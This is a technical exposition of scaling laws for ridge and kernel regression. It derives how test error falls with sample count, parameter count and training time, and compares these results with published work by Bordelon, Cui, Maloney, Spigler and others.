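Suppose $\lambda_k = k^{-\alpha}$ and $\lambda_k w_k^2 = k^{-\beta}$, with noiseless labels and infinite $d$. The calculation first determines how the effective ridge $\kappa$ shrinks as $n$ grows, then how the error depends on $\kappa$.

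### How κ shrinks

Without an explicit ridge, the equation for $\kappa$ is

$$n = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{1+\kappa k^{\alpha}} .$$

The terms fall steadily from nearly 1 to 0, so replacing the sum by an integral from zero changes the right-hand side by less than 1, which is negligible for large $n$. Substituting $u = \kappa^{1/\alpha}k$ then takes $\kappa$ out of the integral:

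$$n \approx \kappa^{-1/\alpha}\int_0^\infty \frac{du}{1+u^\alpha} = C\,\kappa^{-1/\alpha}, \qquad C = \frac{\pi/\alpha}{\sin(\pi/\alpha)} .$$

Hence $\kappa \approx (C/n)^\alpha$. The student learns the directions with $\lambda_k$ above $\kappa$, which are roughly the first $n/C$. The number of learned directions is therefore proportional to $n$ for every $\alpha$, and a steeper spectrum changes only the constant $C$.

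This step needs $\alpha > 1$. Otherwise the sum is infinite for every $\kappa$, and the equation has no solution. A finite $d$ gives a solution, but it depends on $d$ no matter how large $d$ is.

Values of $\alpha$ just above 1 are allowed but awkward, because the weak directions then matter a great deal. If a simulation keeps only the first $d$ directions, and the missing ones are to account for less than a tenth of the sum, $d$ must be about $4n$ for $\alpha = 2$ and about $15{,}000\,n$ for $\alpha = 1.2$.

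### From κ to the error

The error is the squared bias $B$ divided by $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of the error due to variance. The same substitution gives

$$\gamma = \frac1n\sum_k\frac{1}{(1+\kappa k^\alpha)^2} \;\to\; 1-\frac1\alpha .$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ therefore tends to $\alpha$. Variance multiplies the error by a constant and leaves the exponent alone. For the bias,

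$$B = \sum_k k^{-\beta}\,\frac{(\kappa k^\alpha)^2}{(1+\kappa k^\alpha)^2} \approx \kappa^{(\beta-1)/\alpha}\int_0^\infty \frac{u^{2\alpha-\beta}}{(1+u^\alpha)^2}\,du .$$

The integral is finite if $1 < \beta < 2\alpha+1$. The lower limit is the assumption that the total signal is finite, without which even an untrained student has infinite error. The upper limit separates ordinary tasks from very easy ones.

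Between these limits $B$ is proportional to $\kappa^{(\beta-1)/\alpha}$. Since $\kappa$ is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, the exponent $\alpha$ cancels. With the constants included,

$$E \approx \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\sin \pi s}\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^{\beta-1}, \qquad s = \frac{\beta-1}{\alpha},$$

where the first fraction equals 1 at $s = 1$. The power of $n$ depends only on how the signal decays.

Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, reached the same exponents from a different starting point. Their formula has been proved when the numbers of directions and samples are comparable. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover the power laws, which require the number of directions to go to infinity first. Their simulations of ridgeless regression on Gaussian data, with $10^4$ directions, agreed with the formula.

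### A worked example

Let $\alpha = \beta = 2$, so that every teacher weight equals 1 and the signal along direction $k$ is $1/k^2$. Then $C = \pi/2$ and

$$\kappa \approx \left(\frac{\pi}{2n}\right)^2 .$$

Equal weights make the error easy to find. Each term of the bias is

$$\frac{\lambda_k\kappa^2}{(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2} = \kappa\left[\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa} - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2}\right].$$

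Summing over $k$ gives $B = \kappa(n - n\gamma)$, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ leaves $E = n\kappa$. This holds for any spectrum, provided the weights all equal 1 and there is no ridge. Here it gives

$$E \approx \frac{\pi^2}{4n} .$$

With 100 samples the error is about 0.0247. Solving the equation for $\kappa$ with the original sum gives 0.0244, so using the integral instead raises the result by about 1 per cent. Doubling the number of samples halves the error.

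A common rule of thumb is that $n$ samples teach the student the first $n$ directions and nothing else. The error would then be the signal in the remaining directions:

$$\sum_{k>100}\frac{1}{k^2} \approx 0.00995 .$$

This sum also falls as $1/n$, so the rule gives the correct exponent. But for large $n$ the actual error is larger by a factor of $\pi^2/4 \approx 2.5$.

Part of the gap arises because learning has no sharp cutoff. With 100 samples, the average student recovers half of the teacher's weight near direction 64 and still recovers 29 per cent at direction 100. This gradual decline raises the squared bias to $\pi^2/(8n)$, or 0.0123. Variance accounts for the larger part of the gap. Since $\gamma$ is one half, the variance equals the squared bias, which doubles the error.

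The rule of thumb can't overestimate the error in this example. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) lists the leftover signal as a rigorous lower bound when the teacher is a random function whose covariance is the student's kernel, that is, when the weights are independent with equal variance. The bound holds because $n$ noiseless labels are $n$ linear measurements of the teacher's weights. The best $n$ measurements would reveal the first $n$ weights exactly, but random inputs measure less useful combinations.

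### Why very easy tasks stop improving

When $\beta$ exceeds $2\alpha+1$, so little signal lies in the far directions that the first few dominate the error. The student has learned these directions well, but not perfectly. On average it misses a fraction of about $\kappa/\lambda_k$ of the teacher's weight. Squaring this gives

$$E \approx \alpha\,\kappa^2\sum_k \frac{w_k^2}{\lambda_k} \;\propto\; n^{-2\alpha} .$$

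A teacher that uses only the first direction has the same exponent. No task can be easy enough to beat it, because the implicit ridge shrinks every weight, including the largest. The two cases combine into

$$E \propto n^{-\min(\beta-1,\;2\alpha)},$$

with an extra factor of $\log n$ when $\beta$ is exactly $2\alpha+1$.

When $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 8$, the signal beyond the first $n$ directions falls as $n^{-7}$, but the error falls only as $n^{-4}$, so even the rule of thumb's exponent is wrong. The error would fall faster for a student with a steeper spectrum. Bordelon and colleagues conclude that the spectral exponent should be at least $(\beta-1)/2$, and raising it further does not improve the power of $n$. Isotropic teachers never reach the cap of $2\alpha$, because they have $\beta = \alpha$, and $\alpha-1$ is always below $2\alpha$.

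Cui and colleagues write the exponent as $2\alpha\min(r,1)$, using the notation of the source condition, where $\beta - 1 = 2\alpha r$.

### When a fixed ridge takes over

Now keep a small ridge $\delta$ fixed while $n$ grows. The equation for $\kappa$ gains a term:

$$n \approx \frac{\delta}{\kappa} + C\,\kappa^{-1/\alpha} .$$

At first the second term dominates, and the student behaves as if there were no ridge. But the implicit ridge shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$, while the explicit ridge per sample, $\delta/n$, shrinks more slowly. The explicit ridge therefore takes over eventually, at around

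$$n^* \approx \left(\frac{C^\alpha}{\delta}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)} .$$

Bordelon and colleagues give the same crossover without the constant, as $\delta^{-1/(\alpha-1)}$. Far above it, $\kappa \approx \delta/n$ and the number of learned directions grows only as $n^{1/\alpha}$. The variance becomes a vanishing share of the error, and

$$E \propto \left(\frac{\delta}{n}\right)^{\min(\beta-1,\;2\alpha)/\alpha} .$$

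In the worked example, the exponent falls from 1 to one half. A ridge of 0.01 puts the crossover near 250 samples. This ridge raises the error by only 6 per cent with 100 samples, from 0.0247 to 0.0261, but makes it 3.7 times larger with 10,000 samples.

The crossover depends strongly on the spectrum. With the same ridge but $\alpha = 1.2$, $n^*$ is about $2\times10^{14}$, far more samples than anyone would use. A learning curve measured at ordinary sample sizes would show the ridgeless exponent, although the ridge determines the exponent as the number of samples goes to infinity.

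In these noiseless calculations, a ridge can only raise the test error at large $n$. When the labels are noisy, a ridge can lower it by limiting how much noise the student fits.

Cui and colleagues average the squared errors over the samples, so their ridge is $\delta/n$. They let it shrink as $n^{-\ell}$ and find

$$E \propto n^{-\min(\ell,\alpha)\,\min(\beta-1,\;2\alpha)/\alpha} .$$

A constant $\delta$ corresponds to $\ell = 1$. If the averaged ridge stays constant, then $\ell = 0$ and the error stops falling. Cui and colleagues describe the crossover found by Bordelon's group as the case $\ell = 0$, but it is the case $\ell = 1$ because Bordelon's group summed the squared errors. With that correction, the two crossover formulas agree.

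Favero assumes Gaussian features, $1 < \beta < 2\alpha+1$, and an averaged ridge that goes to zero more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, and proves that the error then scales as the total signal in directions whose eigenvalues are below the ridge. This confirms the formula of Cui and colleagues for $\ell$ below one half, but it doesn't cover a constant $\delta$.

### The same exponent from a lattice

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart derived the ridgeless exponent without replicas or Gaussian features in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2020). Their paper first appeared in 2019, and Bordelon's group credits them with deriving the exponent independently.

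Spigler and colleagues take inputs from a space of dimension $D$. The teacher is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, and the student is ridgeless kernel regression. Both kernels are translation-invariant (they depend only on the distance between two points), so the natural directions are waves. At high frequency $\omega$, the Fourier transform of the teacher's kernel decays as $|\omega|^{-\alpha_T}$ and that of the student's as $|\omega|^{-\alpha_S}$. Both kernels must also be positive definite, with a finite value at zero distance and a Fourier transform that stays finite at low frequency.

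The training inputs form a regular lattice in a periodic cube, with the spacing between neighbouring points proportional to $n^{-1/D}$. Waves whose frequencies differ by integer multiples of $2\pi$ divided by this spacing take identical values at every lattice point, so the training labels determine only the sum of their amplitudes. The student divides that sum among the waves in proportion to the Fourier transform of its own kernel, so most of it goes to the wave with the lowest frequency.

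This division produces errors in both directions:

- The student misses signal at frequencies above about $n^{1/D}$ and assigns it to lower frequencies instead. The resulting error is of the order of the total high-frequency signal, $n^{-(\alpha_T-D)/D}$.
- The student also assigns a small part of the low-frequency signal to high frequencies. That part is proportional to $n^{-\alpha_S/D}$, and the squared error to $n^{-2\alpha_S/D}$.

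The larger error determines the rate:

$$E \propto n^{-\frac1D\min(\alpha_T-D,\;2\alpha_S)} .$$

To translate this into the present notation, count the waves. The number with frequency below $|\omega|$ grows as $|\omega|^D$, so the $k$-th wave has frequency of about $k^{1/D}$. Its eigenvalue is proportional to $k^{-\alpha_S/D}$ and its signal to $k^{-\alpha_T/D}$. Hence

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_S}{D}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha_T}{D},$$

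and the exponent is again $\min(\beta-1, 2\alpha)$. The condition that the kernels are finite at zero distance becomes $\alpha > 1$ and $\beta > 1$. In their own paper, Spigler and colleagues use $\beta$ for the exponent of the learning curve, which is a different quantity.

Two common kernels illustrate the formula. The Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with distance, has a Fourier exponent of $D+1$. The Gaussian kernel is much smoother, and its Fourier transform falls faster than any power of frequency.

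| Teacher's kernel | Student's kernel | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Exponent of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Laplace | $1+1/D$ | $1+1/D$ | $1/D$ |
| Laplace | Gaussian | $1+1/D$ | infinite | $1/D$ |
| Gaussian | Laplace | infinite | $1+1/D$ | $2+2/D$ |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | infinite | infinite | faster than any power |

A smoother student does not improve the exponent when the teacher is Laplace. With a Gaussian teacher, the Laplace student caps the error's rate of decay at $2\alpha$.

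The formula also shows why high-dimensional tasks are hard. When the student is smooth enough, the exponent is $2q/D$, where $q = (\alpha_T-D)/2$ is roughly the number of derivatives the teacher has. In 100 dimensions, the teacher needs about 25 derivatives for the exponent to be one half. As the dimension grows with $q$ fixed, the exponent goes to zero.

The theorem applies to points on a lattice, so it does not cover the random samples treated in the replica calculation. Spigler and colleagues conjecture that random points give the same exponent, because the typical distance to the nearest neighbour also shrinks as $n^{-1/D}$. They say the conjecture can be proved in one dimension using earlier results on interpolating random functions. In higher dimensions their evidence is numerical. They drew points at random on spheres of several dimensions, and the fitted exponents moved towards the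 prediction as $n$ increased. They also checked that the formula of Bordelon's group leads to the same exponent.

The agreement does not extend to every input distribution.

 

*Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2022) studies a task where the label is the sign of one coordinate and the input density vanishes at the boundary between the two classes. For regression with a Laplace kernel, the replica formula is accurate when the ridge is well above a crossover value, which shrinks as a power of $n$, and fails when the ridge is well below it. With no ridge, the predicted exponent is correct only in the limit of infinite input dimension. The paper has rigorous results for a one-dimensional model and uses scaling arguments in higher dimensions. This failure does not occur for Gaussian inputs, but for other inputs the ridgeless exponent can be wrong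 even where the formula is accurate with a larger ridge.

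## What happens when the number of parameters is the limit?

A student with $m$ parameters has some error even with unlimited data, because its random subspace cannot represent part of the teacher. According to Bahri and colleagues, this error falls with $m$ at the same rate as an unlimited model's error falls with $n$.

### The four regimes

Their model has an isotropic teacher, noiseless labels and a student trained to convergence. Either $n$ or $m$ can grow, and either one can be much larger than the other, which makes four cases:

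| | $n$ much larger than $m$ | $m$ much larger than $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ grows | gap to the plateau $\propto n^{-1}$ | error $\propto n^{-(\alpha-1)}$ |
| $m$ grows | error $\propto m^{-(\alpha-1)}$ | gap to the plateau $\propto m^{-1}$ |

The exponents of 1 come from a direct expansion. With the features fixed, their covariance matrix measured on $n$ samples differs from the true one by an error with mean zero and variance of order $1/n$. Bahri and colleagues insert this error into the exact expression for the test error and expand. The first-order term averages to zero, so the leading correction is proportional to $1/n$, with a coefficient that depends on fourth moments of the data. The argument doesn't require a power-law spectrum or an isotropic teacher, but it does require $n$ to be well above $m$, because the expansion contains the inverse of an $m \times m$ covariance matrix,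 which $n$ samples estimate badly when $n$ is close to $m$. The same steps, applied to the matrix of inner products between training inputs, give the $1/m$ correction.

They derive the exponent $\alpha-1$ for $n$ from the replica formula. Their $\kappa$ is $n$ times the one used here, so it falls as $n^{-(\alpha-1)}$ instead of $n^{-\alpha}$. They also give a simpler argument for steep spectra. The leading eigenvectors measured on the samples nearly coincide with the true ones, so the student learns about $n$ directions, and the error is the signal in the remaining directions.

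They do not calculate the exponent for $m$ separately. They infer it from the exponent for $n$, because the exact expressions for the two errors turn into each other when one swaps the projection onto random features with the projection onto random training points. They call this a duality. Their paper also contains two theorems, but these are upper bounds for smooth functions on a low-dimensional surface and do not establish the exponents of the linear model.

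The experiments use MNIST images of handwritten digits. Randomly initialised networks turn each image into a large set of features. The teacher is a random linear function of these features, and the student receives only a projection of them. Pooling neighbouring pixels before computing the features changes how the spectrum decays. In the two variance-limited cases, the measured exponent stayed near 1 however coarse the images were. In the other two cases, it changed with the spectrum, roughly as the theory predicts. Because the random teacher generates the labels, the experiments test the step from spectrum to exponent but not the assumption that the teacher is isotropic.

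### The error with unlimited samples

The exponent for $m$ can be derived from the replica result for $n$ samples, which already contains the required average, so no analogy is needed.

With unlimited samples and no ridge, training minimises the test error itself:

$$E = \min_\theta \sum_k \lambda_k\bigl(w_k - (A^\top\theta)_k\bigr)^2 .$$

If we multiply every coordinate of the weight space by $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, the teacher becomes the vector with coordinates $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,w_k$, and the student can be any linear combination of the $m$ rescaled rows of $A$. The error is the squared distance from the teacher to the subspace these rows span.

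If the entries of $A$ are standard Gaussian numbers, a rescaled row has independent Gaussian coordinates with variances $\lambda_k$. A training input has exactly the same distribution. The subspace is therefore as random as the one spanned by $m$ training inputs, and the average projection onto that one is known. A ridgeless student with unlimited parameters projects the teacher onto the span of its inputs, and on average it recovers the fraction $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\kappa)$ of the weight in direction $k$. The squared distance involves the complementary fraction, so

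$$E = \sum_k \lambda_k w_k^2\,\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_k+\kappa}, \qquad m = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa}.$$

The second equation is the ridgeless equation for $\kappa$ with $m$ in place of $n$. When parameters are the limit, the error formula contains the unlearned fraction $\kappa/(\lambda_k+\kappa)$ to the first power, without the square and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front that appear when samples are the limit.

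For an isotropic teacher with unit weights, the two formulas agree. The sum becomes $\kappa\sum_k\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\kappa) = m\kappa$, the mirror image of the earlier result $E = n\kappa$. With a power-law spectrum, $\kappa \approx (C/m)^\alpha$ with the same constant $C$ as before, and hence

$$E \approx C^\alpha\, m^{-(\alpha-1)} .$$

In the worked example with $\alpha=\beta=2$, a student with 100 parameters and unlimited data has an error of 0.0244, the same as a student with unlimited parameters and 100 samples.

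### Why samples and parameters can trade places

The agreement is exact, and it extends to finite $n$ and $m$ with any ridge. To see this, write the training inputs as $X = \Lambda^{1/2}G$ and the projection as $A^\top = H$, where $G$ and $H$ are $d\times n$ and $d \times m$ matrices of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Let $F = G^\top\Lambda^{1/2}H$ be the matrix of training features. For noiseless labels the ridge solution leaves

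$$\Lambda^{1/2}(w-\hat w) = R\,w, \qquad R = \Lambda^{1/2} - \Lambda^{1/2}H\,(F^\top F+\delta I)^{-1}F^\top G^\top\Lambda^{1/2}.$$

The excess error is the squared length of $Rw$. Its average over isotropic teachers with unit variance is the sum of the squares of the entries of $R$. Transposing $R$ leaves that sum unchanged and gives the same expression with $G$ and $H$ exchanged, so a problem with $n$ samples and $m$ parameters has the same average error as one with $m$ samples and $n$ parameters.

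This argument uses no replicas or large-size limits. It assumes that the teacher is isotropic, since otherwise some columns of $R$ would count more than others, and that the labels are noiseless, since noise attaches to samples and has no counterpart among the parameters. Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, derives the symmetry by mapping sets of diagrams in a perturbative expansion onto each other, and also finds that label noise breaks it.

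The symmetry can also hold approximately outside these conditions. Bahri and colleagues used features from EfficientNet-B5, an image-recognition network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, to fit the real labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. The curve of test loss against the number of features matched the curve against the number of samples, with both a small ridge and a tuned one.

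### When both are finite

Write $E_m$ for the error of the best student in the subspace, and suppose that $n$ is finite but larger than $m$, with no ridge. For Gaussian inputs, the part of the label that the features cannot express is statistically independent of the features. To the student it looks exactly like label noise of variance $E_m$. A standard result for least squares with Gaussian inputs says that noise of variance $s^2$ adds $s^2m/(n-m-1)$ to the error, so

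$$E = E_m\left(1+\frac{m}{n-m-1}\right) \approx \frac{E_m}{1-m/n}.$$

This holds for any teacher. For an isotropic one, the symmetry supplies the other half, and the result is the joint formula of Maloney and colleagues. In the present notation, with unit teacher weights and $\kappa_m$ or $\kappa_n$ for the solution with that number on the left of the equation for $\kappa$, it reads

$$E = \begin{cases} \dfrac{m\,\kappa_m}{1-m/n}, & m<n,\\[2ex] \dfrac{n\,\kappa_n}{1-n/m}, & n<m.\end{cases}$$

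The formula covers all four regimes. For example, when $n$ is much larger than $m$, the gap to the plateau is about $E_m\,m/n$, which is the variance-limited law with its coefficient.

Maloney and colleagues derived the formula with diagrams. They expand the matrix inverse in the ridge solution in powers of $1/\delta$, so that every term is an average of a product of Gaussian matrices. Each average is a sum over all ways of pairing the matrices, and each pairing can be drawn as a diagram with arcs joining the paired matrices. At large $n$ and $m$ the dominant diagrams are the planar ones, whose arcs do not cross. These sum to a self-consistent equation like the one for $\kappa$. The calculation averages over the data first and the projection second. The second average is feasible only in the ridgeless limit, because there a factor that otherwise depends on the projection reduces to $1/(n/m-1)$.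 For $m$ above $n$, they swap the roles of the data and the projection.

The method avoids the replica trick, which analytically continues the number of copies of the system to zero, and it could in principle give the next corrections in $1/n$. Simulations with 6,000 directions agreed closely with the formula.

The denominator makes the error diverge at $n = m$. In the worked example with 100 parameters, the formula gives an error that rises from 0.10 with 50 samples to 0.27 with 90, then falls to 0.05 with 200. For this spectrum, the best sample size below $m$ is about $m/2$, and the student does not improve on the error at that size until $n$ passes about $4m/3$. The peak occurs even without label noise, because the signal outside the subspace acts as noise and a student with as many parameters as samples fits all of it.

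### What a ridge changes

A positive ridge removes the divergence. Maloney and colleagues searched numerically for the ridge with the lowest test error and found that the results followed

$$E \approx C^\alpha\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

This is the formula of Kaplan and colleagues with the two exponents set equal. It is only a fit to simulations, with the constant taken from the ridgeless calculation. Zhang later solved the same model for every value of the ridge by summing the planar diagrams to all orders, which lets one calculate the best ridge and the resulting error.

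The optimum can also be found from the formulas already given. Treat the projection as fixed, apply the replica formula to ridge regression on the $m$ features, and then average over the projection with the equation for $\kappa$. For an isotropic teacher and a power-law spectrum, the result is

$$E = \frac{C^\alpha K^{1-\alpha}\,nm}{\alpha nm-(\alpha-1)(n+m)K+(\alpha-2)K^2}, \qquad K = \sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa}.$$

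$K$ is the soft count of learned directions. Without a ridge penalty, it equals the smaller of $n$ and $m$, which recovers the joint formula. It shrinks as the penalty grows.

For $\alpha = 2$ the last term in the denominator vanishes and the error is smallest at $K = nm/(n+m)$, where it equals $\frac{\pi^2}{4}\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$, so the fit is exact for this spectrum, one of those that Maloney and colleagues simulated. The best ridge is $\delta = \pi^2/4$ for all $n$ and $m$, if the entries of $A$ have variance 1. For other spectra the fit has the right exponent but is only approximate. At $n=m$ it is about 9 per cent too low for $\alpha = 1.25$ and 39 per cent too high for $\alpha = 3$.

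With a tuned ridge, Maloney and colleagues conclude that $n$ and $m$ should grow at the same rate. If the budget fixes the product $nm$ or the sum $n+m$, $1/n+1/m$ is smallest when $n=m$. Their intuition is that each new sample reveals one more direction and the model needs one more parameter to store it. They note that Hoffmann and colleagues also found equal scaling for language models, but warn that results for linear models may not carry over to networks that learn their own features.

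Without a ridge penalty, the test error peaks at $n=m$, but it is still best to grow $n$ and $m$ in proportion. For $\alpha=2$ and a fixed product $nm$, the ridgeless error is lowest when one of them is three times the other. This error is 30 per cent higher than that of the tuned ridge at $n=m$, so avoiding the peak gives most of the benefit of the ridge.

### When the directions run out

Everything so far assumes that $d$ is much larger than $n$ and $m$. Maloney and colleagues also ask what happens when it isn't.

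If $m$ exceeds $d$, only the samples limit the student, and its noiseless error vanishes at $n = d$. Just below that point, and for $m$ far above $d$, the error is

$$E \approx (\alpha+1)\,d^{-(\alpha-1)}\left(1-\frac nd\right).$$

The error falls below the power law well before $n$ reaches $d$. For $\alpha=2$, it is about 8 per cent lower when $n$ is a tenth of $d$ and 45 per cent lower when $n$ is half of $d$.

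If the student has fewer than $d$ parameters, its error stays at the plateau $E_m$ no matter how far the number of samples $n$ exceeds $d$. The error reaches zero only when the number of parameters and the number of samples are both at least $d$.

The fit agrees with simulations again if $(1/d)^{\alpha-1}$ is subtracted from the bracketed power, provided the ridge is tuned and the numbers of parameters and training examples are both below $d$, the number of directions in the data. Maloney and colleagues suggest fitting this corrected formula to language models to estimate $d$ for text. In 2022 they saw no downward bend in published results, which would mean that the models and datasets of the time were still far smaller than $d$.

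### Easy tasks break the symmetry

For a teacher that is not isotropic, the error with unlimited samples is

$$E \approx \sum_k k^{-\beta}\,\frac{\kappa k^\alpha}{1+\kappa k^\alpha} \approx \kappa^{(\beta-1)/\alpha}\int_0^\infty\frac{u^{\alpha-\beta}}{1+u^\alpha}\,du .$$

The integral is finite for $1<\beta<\alpha+1$, and the exponent is then $\beta-1$, the same as when samples are the limit. At $m = n$, the error of the student limited by parameters is $1/(\alpha+1-\beta)$ times that of the student limited by samples. This ratio is 1 for an isotropic teacher and 1.33 for the exponents $\alpha=1.25$ and $\beta=1.5$ that Bordelon and colleagues simulated. It grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches $\alpha+1$.

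Beyond $\beta = \alpha+1$ the teacher's squared weights have a finite sum, the leading directions dominate the error, and

$$E \approx \kappa\sum_k w_k^2 \;\propto\; m^{-\alpha}.$$

The two cases combine into $E \propto m^{-\min(\beta-1,\,\alpha)}$, with an extra logarithm at the boundary. For samples the cap was $2\alpha$.

Bordelon and colleagues state a cap of $2\alpha$ for both exponents. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=4$, their exponent for $m$ is 3, while the formula above gives 2. The error is about $4\times10^{-4}$ with $m=100$ and unlimited samples, but about $6\times10^{-6}$ with 100 samples and unlimited parameters. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold cuts the error by a factor of 100, while increasing the number of samples tenfold cuts it by a factor of 1,000.

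The lower cap is the right one, and it follows from their own equations. In the limit of long training with infinite $n$, their dynamical theory gives an error with two parts, the squared bias and the variance from the random projection. For direction $k$, the squared bias is a fraction $\kappa^2/(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2$ of the signal and the variance is a fraction $\kappa\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2$, which add up to $\kappa/(\lambda_k+\kappa)$. The appendix that derives the power law for $m$ keeps only the squared bias. The parallel derivation for $n$ also leaves out the variance, but this changes only the constant, because the variance there is a fixed share of the error.

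A teacher that uses only the first direction confirms the cap without replicas. Let $a_k$ be the $k$-th column of $A$, which contains the amounts of direction $k$ in the $m$ features. The student minimises

$$\lambda_1(w_1-a_1\cdot\theta)^2+\theta^\top S\,\theta, \qquad S = \sum_{k\ge2}\lambda_k\,a_ka_k^\top .$$

The second term is the price of mixing. Any combination of features that reproduces direction 1 also brings in unwanted amounts of the others. The minimum is

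$$E = \frac{\lambda_1w_1^2}{1+\lambda_1\,a_1^\top S^{-1}a_1}.$$

The squared length of $a_1$ is about $m$. The smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is at least of order $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$, because the directions far beyond the $m$-th together add nearly the same amount to every eigenvalue. So $a_1^\top S^{-1}a_1$ grows no faster than $m^\alpha$, and the error falls no faster than $m^{-\alpha}$. On average, the contributions of different directions to the error add up, so this limit holds for every teacher with any signal in the first direction.

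The cap of $2\alpha$ applies to an infinite ensemble of students, but not to a single student. If we train many students on unlimited data, each with its own random projection, and average their predictions, the unwanted contributions cancel because they differ from one student to the next. Only the squared bias remains, which gives the ensemble the exponent $\min(\beta-1, 2\alpha)$.

The rates of Defilippis and colleagues agree with the lower cap. Bordelon and colleagues could not have seen the difference in their simulations, because both formulas give 0.5 for the exponents they chose.

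It also does not affect the image task they analysed. For a residual network on an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, the kernel of the untrained network had $\alpha\approx2$, and the signal beyond the first $k$ directions fell only as $k^{-0.15}$. That makes $\beta$ about 1.15, far below 3, where the exponents for samples and parameters begin to differ.

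## What happens when training time is the limit?

With unlimited samples and parameters, the student eventually learns the teacher exactly, but it learns slowly in directions where the data vary little. The resulting power law can be derived with just an integral. The derivations use statistical physics only when $n$ or $m$ is also finite.

### The elementary case

Let training follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on half the average squared error. With $n$ and $m$ infinite, the directions don't interact, and the student's error in the $k$-th weight decays at the rate $\lambda_k$:

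$$w_k-\hat w_k(t) = w_k\,e^{-\lambda_k t}, \qquad E(t) = \sum_k k^{-\beta}\,e^{-2k^{-\alpha}t}.$$

Replace the sum by an integral and substitute $u = 2tk^{-\alpha}$. For large $t$,

$$E(t) \approx \frac{\Gamma(s)}{\alpha}\,(2t)^{-s}, \qquad s = \frac{\beta-1}{\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. In the worked example with $\alpha=\beta=2$, the error is about $0.886/\sqrt{2t}$. Matching the error of a fully trained student with 100 samples takes $t \approx 645$, and matching 200 samples takes four times as long.

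The integral converges for every $\beta$ above 1, so this exponent has no cap. The fraction of a leading weight that the student has not yet learned is $e^{-\lambda_k t}$, which soon becomes negligible. When $n$ or $m$ is the limit instead, that fraction shrinks only as a power of $n$ or $m$.

The exponent depends on what training adjusts. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) studies models that perform regression internally on examples in their input. In these models, training adjusts a number $\gamma$ that replaces $t$ in the error formula. If the error falls as $\gamma^{-p}$, gradient flow gives $d\gamma/dt \propto \gamma^{-p-1}$, so $\gamma$ grows as $t^{1/(p+2)}$ and the error falls as $t^{-p/(p+2)}$. For example, if $p = 0.5$, the error falls as $t^{-0.2}$.

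### Why finite n or m makes it hard

Bordelon and colleagues divide the features by $\sqrt m$, so that the speed of training has a limit as $m$ grows. With $A$ made of independent entries of variance 1, and no label noise, the vector of weight errors $v = w-\hat w$ obeys

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -Mv, \qquad M = \Bigl(\tfrac1m A^\top A\Bigr)\Bigl(\tfrac1n XX^\top\Bigr).$$

For infinite $n$ and $m$, the first factor of $M$ is the identity and the second is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. At finite size, $M$ is a product of two random matrices. $M$ then mixes the directions, and its rank is at most the smaller of $n$ and $m$, so part of the error never decays. The solution $v(t) = e^{-Mt}w$ involves every eigenvalue of $M$, and the test error is quadratic in $v$, so computing its average requires averaging a product of two matrix exponentials.

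Some later work avoids the difficulty by changing the model. In *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026), the student's projection selects the first $m$ directions instead of forming $m$ random mixtures.

A simple identity connects the time-dependent problem to the ridge calculations:

$$\int_0^\infty \rho\,e^{-\rho t}\,v(t)\,dt = \rho\,(M+\rho I)^{-1}w .$$

The right-hand side is the weight error of ridge regression with $\rho = \delta/n$. Ridge regression therefore gives the same weights as gradient flow averaged over an exponentially distributed stopping time with mean $1/\rho$. This holds for every dataset and projection. If the average weights are known for every ridge, inverting the integral gives the average weights at every time.

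### Dynamical mean-field theory

Dynamical mean-field theory is a physics technique for large systems whose variables influence each other over time. For each variable, it replaces the influence of all the others with random noise and a memory of that variable's own past. The statistics of the noise and the strength of the memory must be consistent with the behaviour of the variables.

Bordelon and colleagues split the multiplication by $M$ into four steps, each of which multiplies by a random matrix or its transpose. The first step turns the weight errors into errors on the $n$ training samples. The next three map these back to the $d$ directions, then to the $m$ features, and then to the $d$ directions again, where they change the weights.

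Consider a single training sample, and let $r(t)$ be the student's error on it. If we add this sample to a large training set,

$$r(t) = u(t) + \frac1n\int_0^t R(t-t')\,r(t')\,dt' .$$

Here $u(t)$ is the error the student would have made without training on the sample. It is nearly Gaussian because it is a sum of many small independent terms. The integral describes how the sample's earlier errors affect its present error by changing the weights. $R$ is negative, since training on a sample reduces the error on it. This is a time-dependent version of the derivation that adds one sample at a time. The same argument applies to an added feature and an added direction.

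The theory then needs only two kinds of averages:

- A correlation function compares the errors at two times. The most important one is $C_0(t,t') = \sum_k\lambda_k v_k(t)v_k(t')$, which equals the excess error when $t=t'$.
- A response function, such as $R$, measures how much a small push at one time changes the errors later.

Bordelon and colleagues also derive the equations from a path integral, which averages over all possible training trajectories. Neither derivation needs replicas. A dataset and starting point together determine a single trajectory, so the normalising factor that the replica trick would have to remove is always 1.

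The equations contain the ratios $n/d$ and $m/d$ in the proportional limit, and $n$ and $m$ themselves if $d$ is infinite from the start. The power laws come from the equations with infinite $d$.

### The equations in Fourier space

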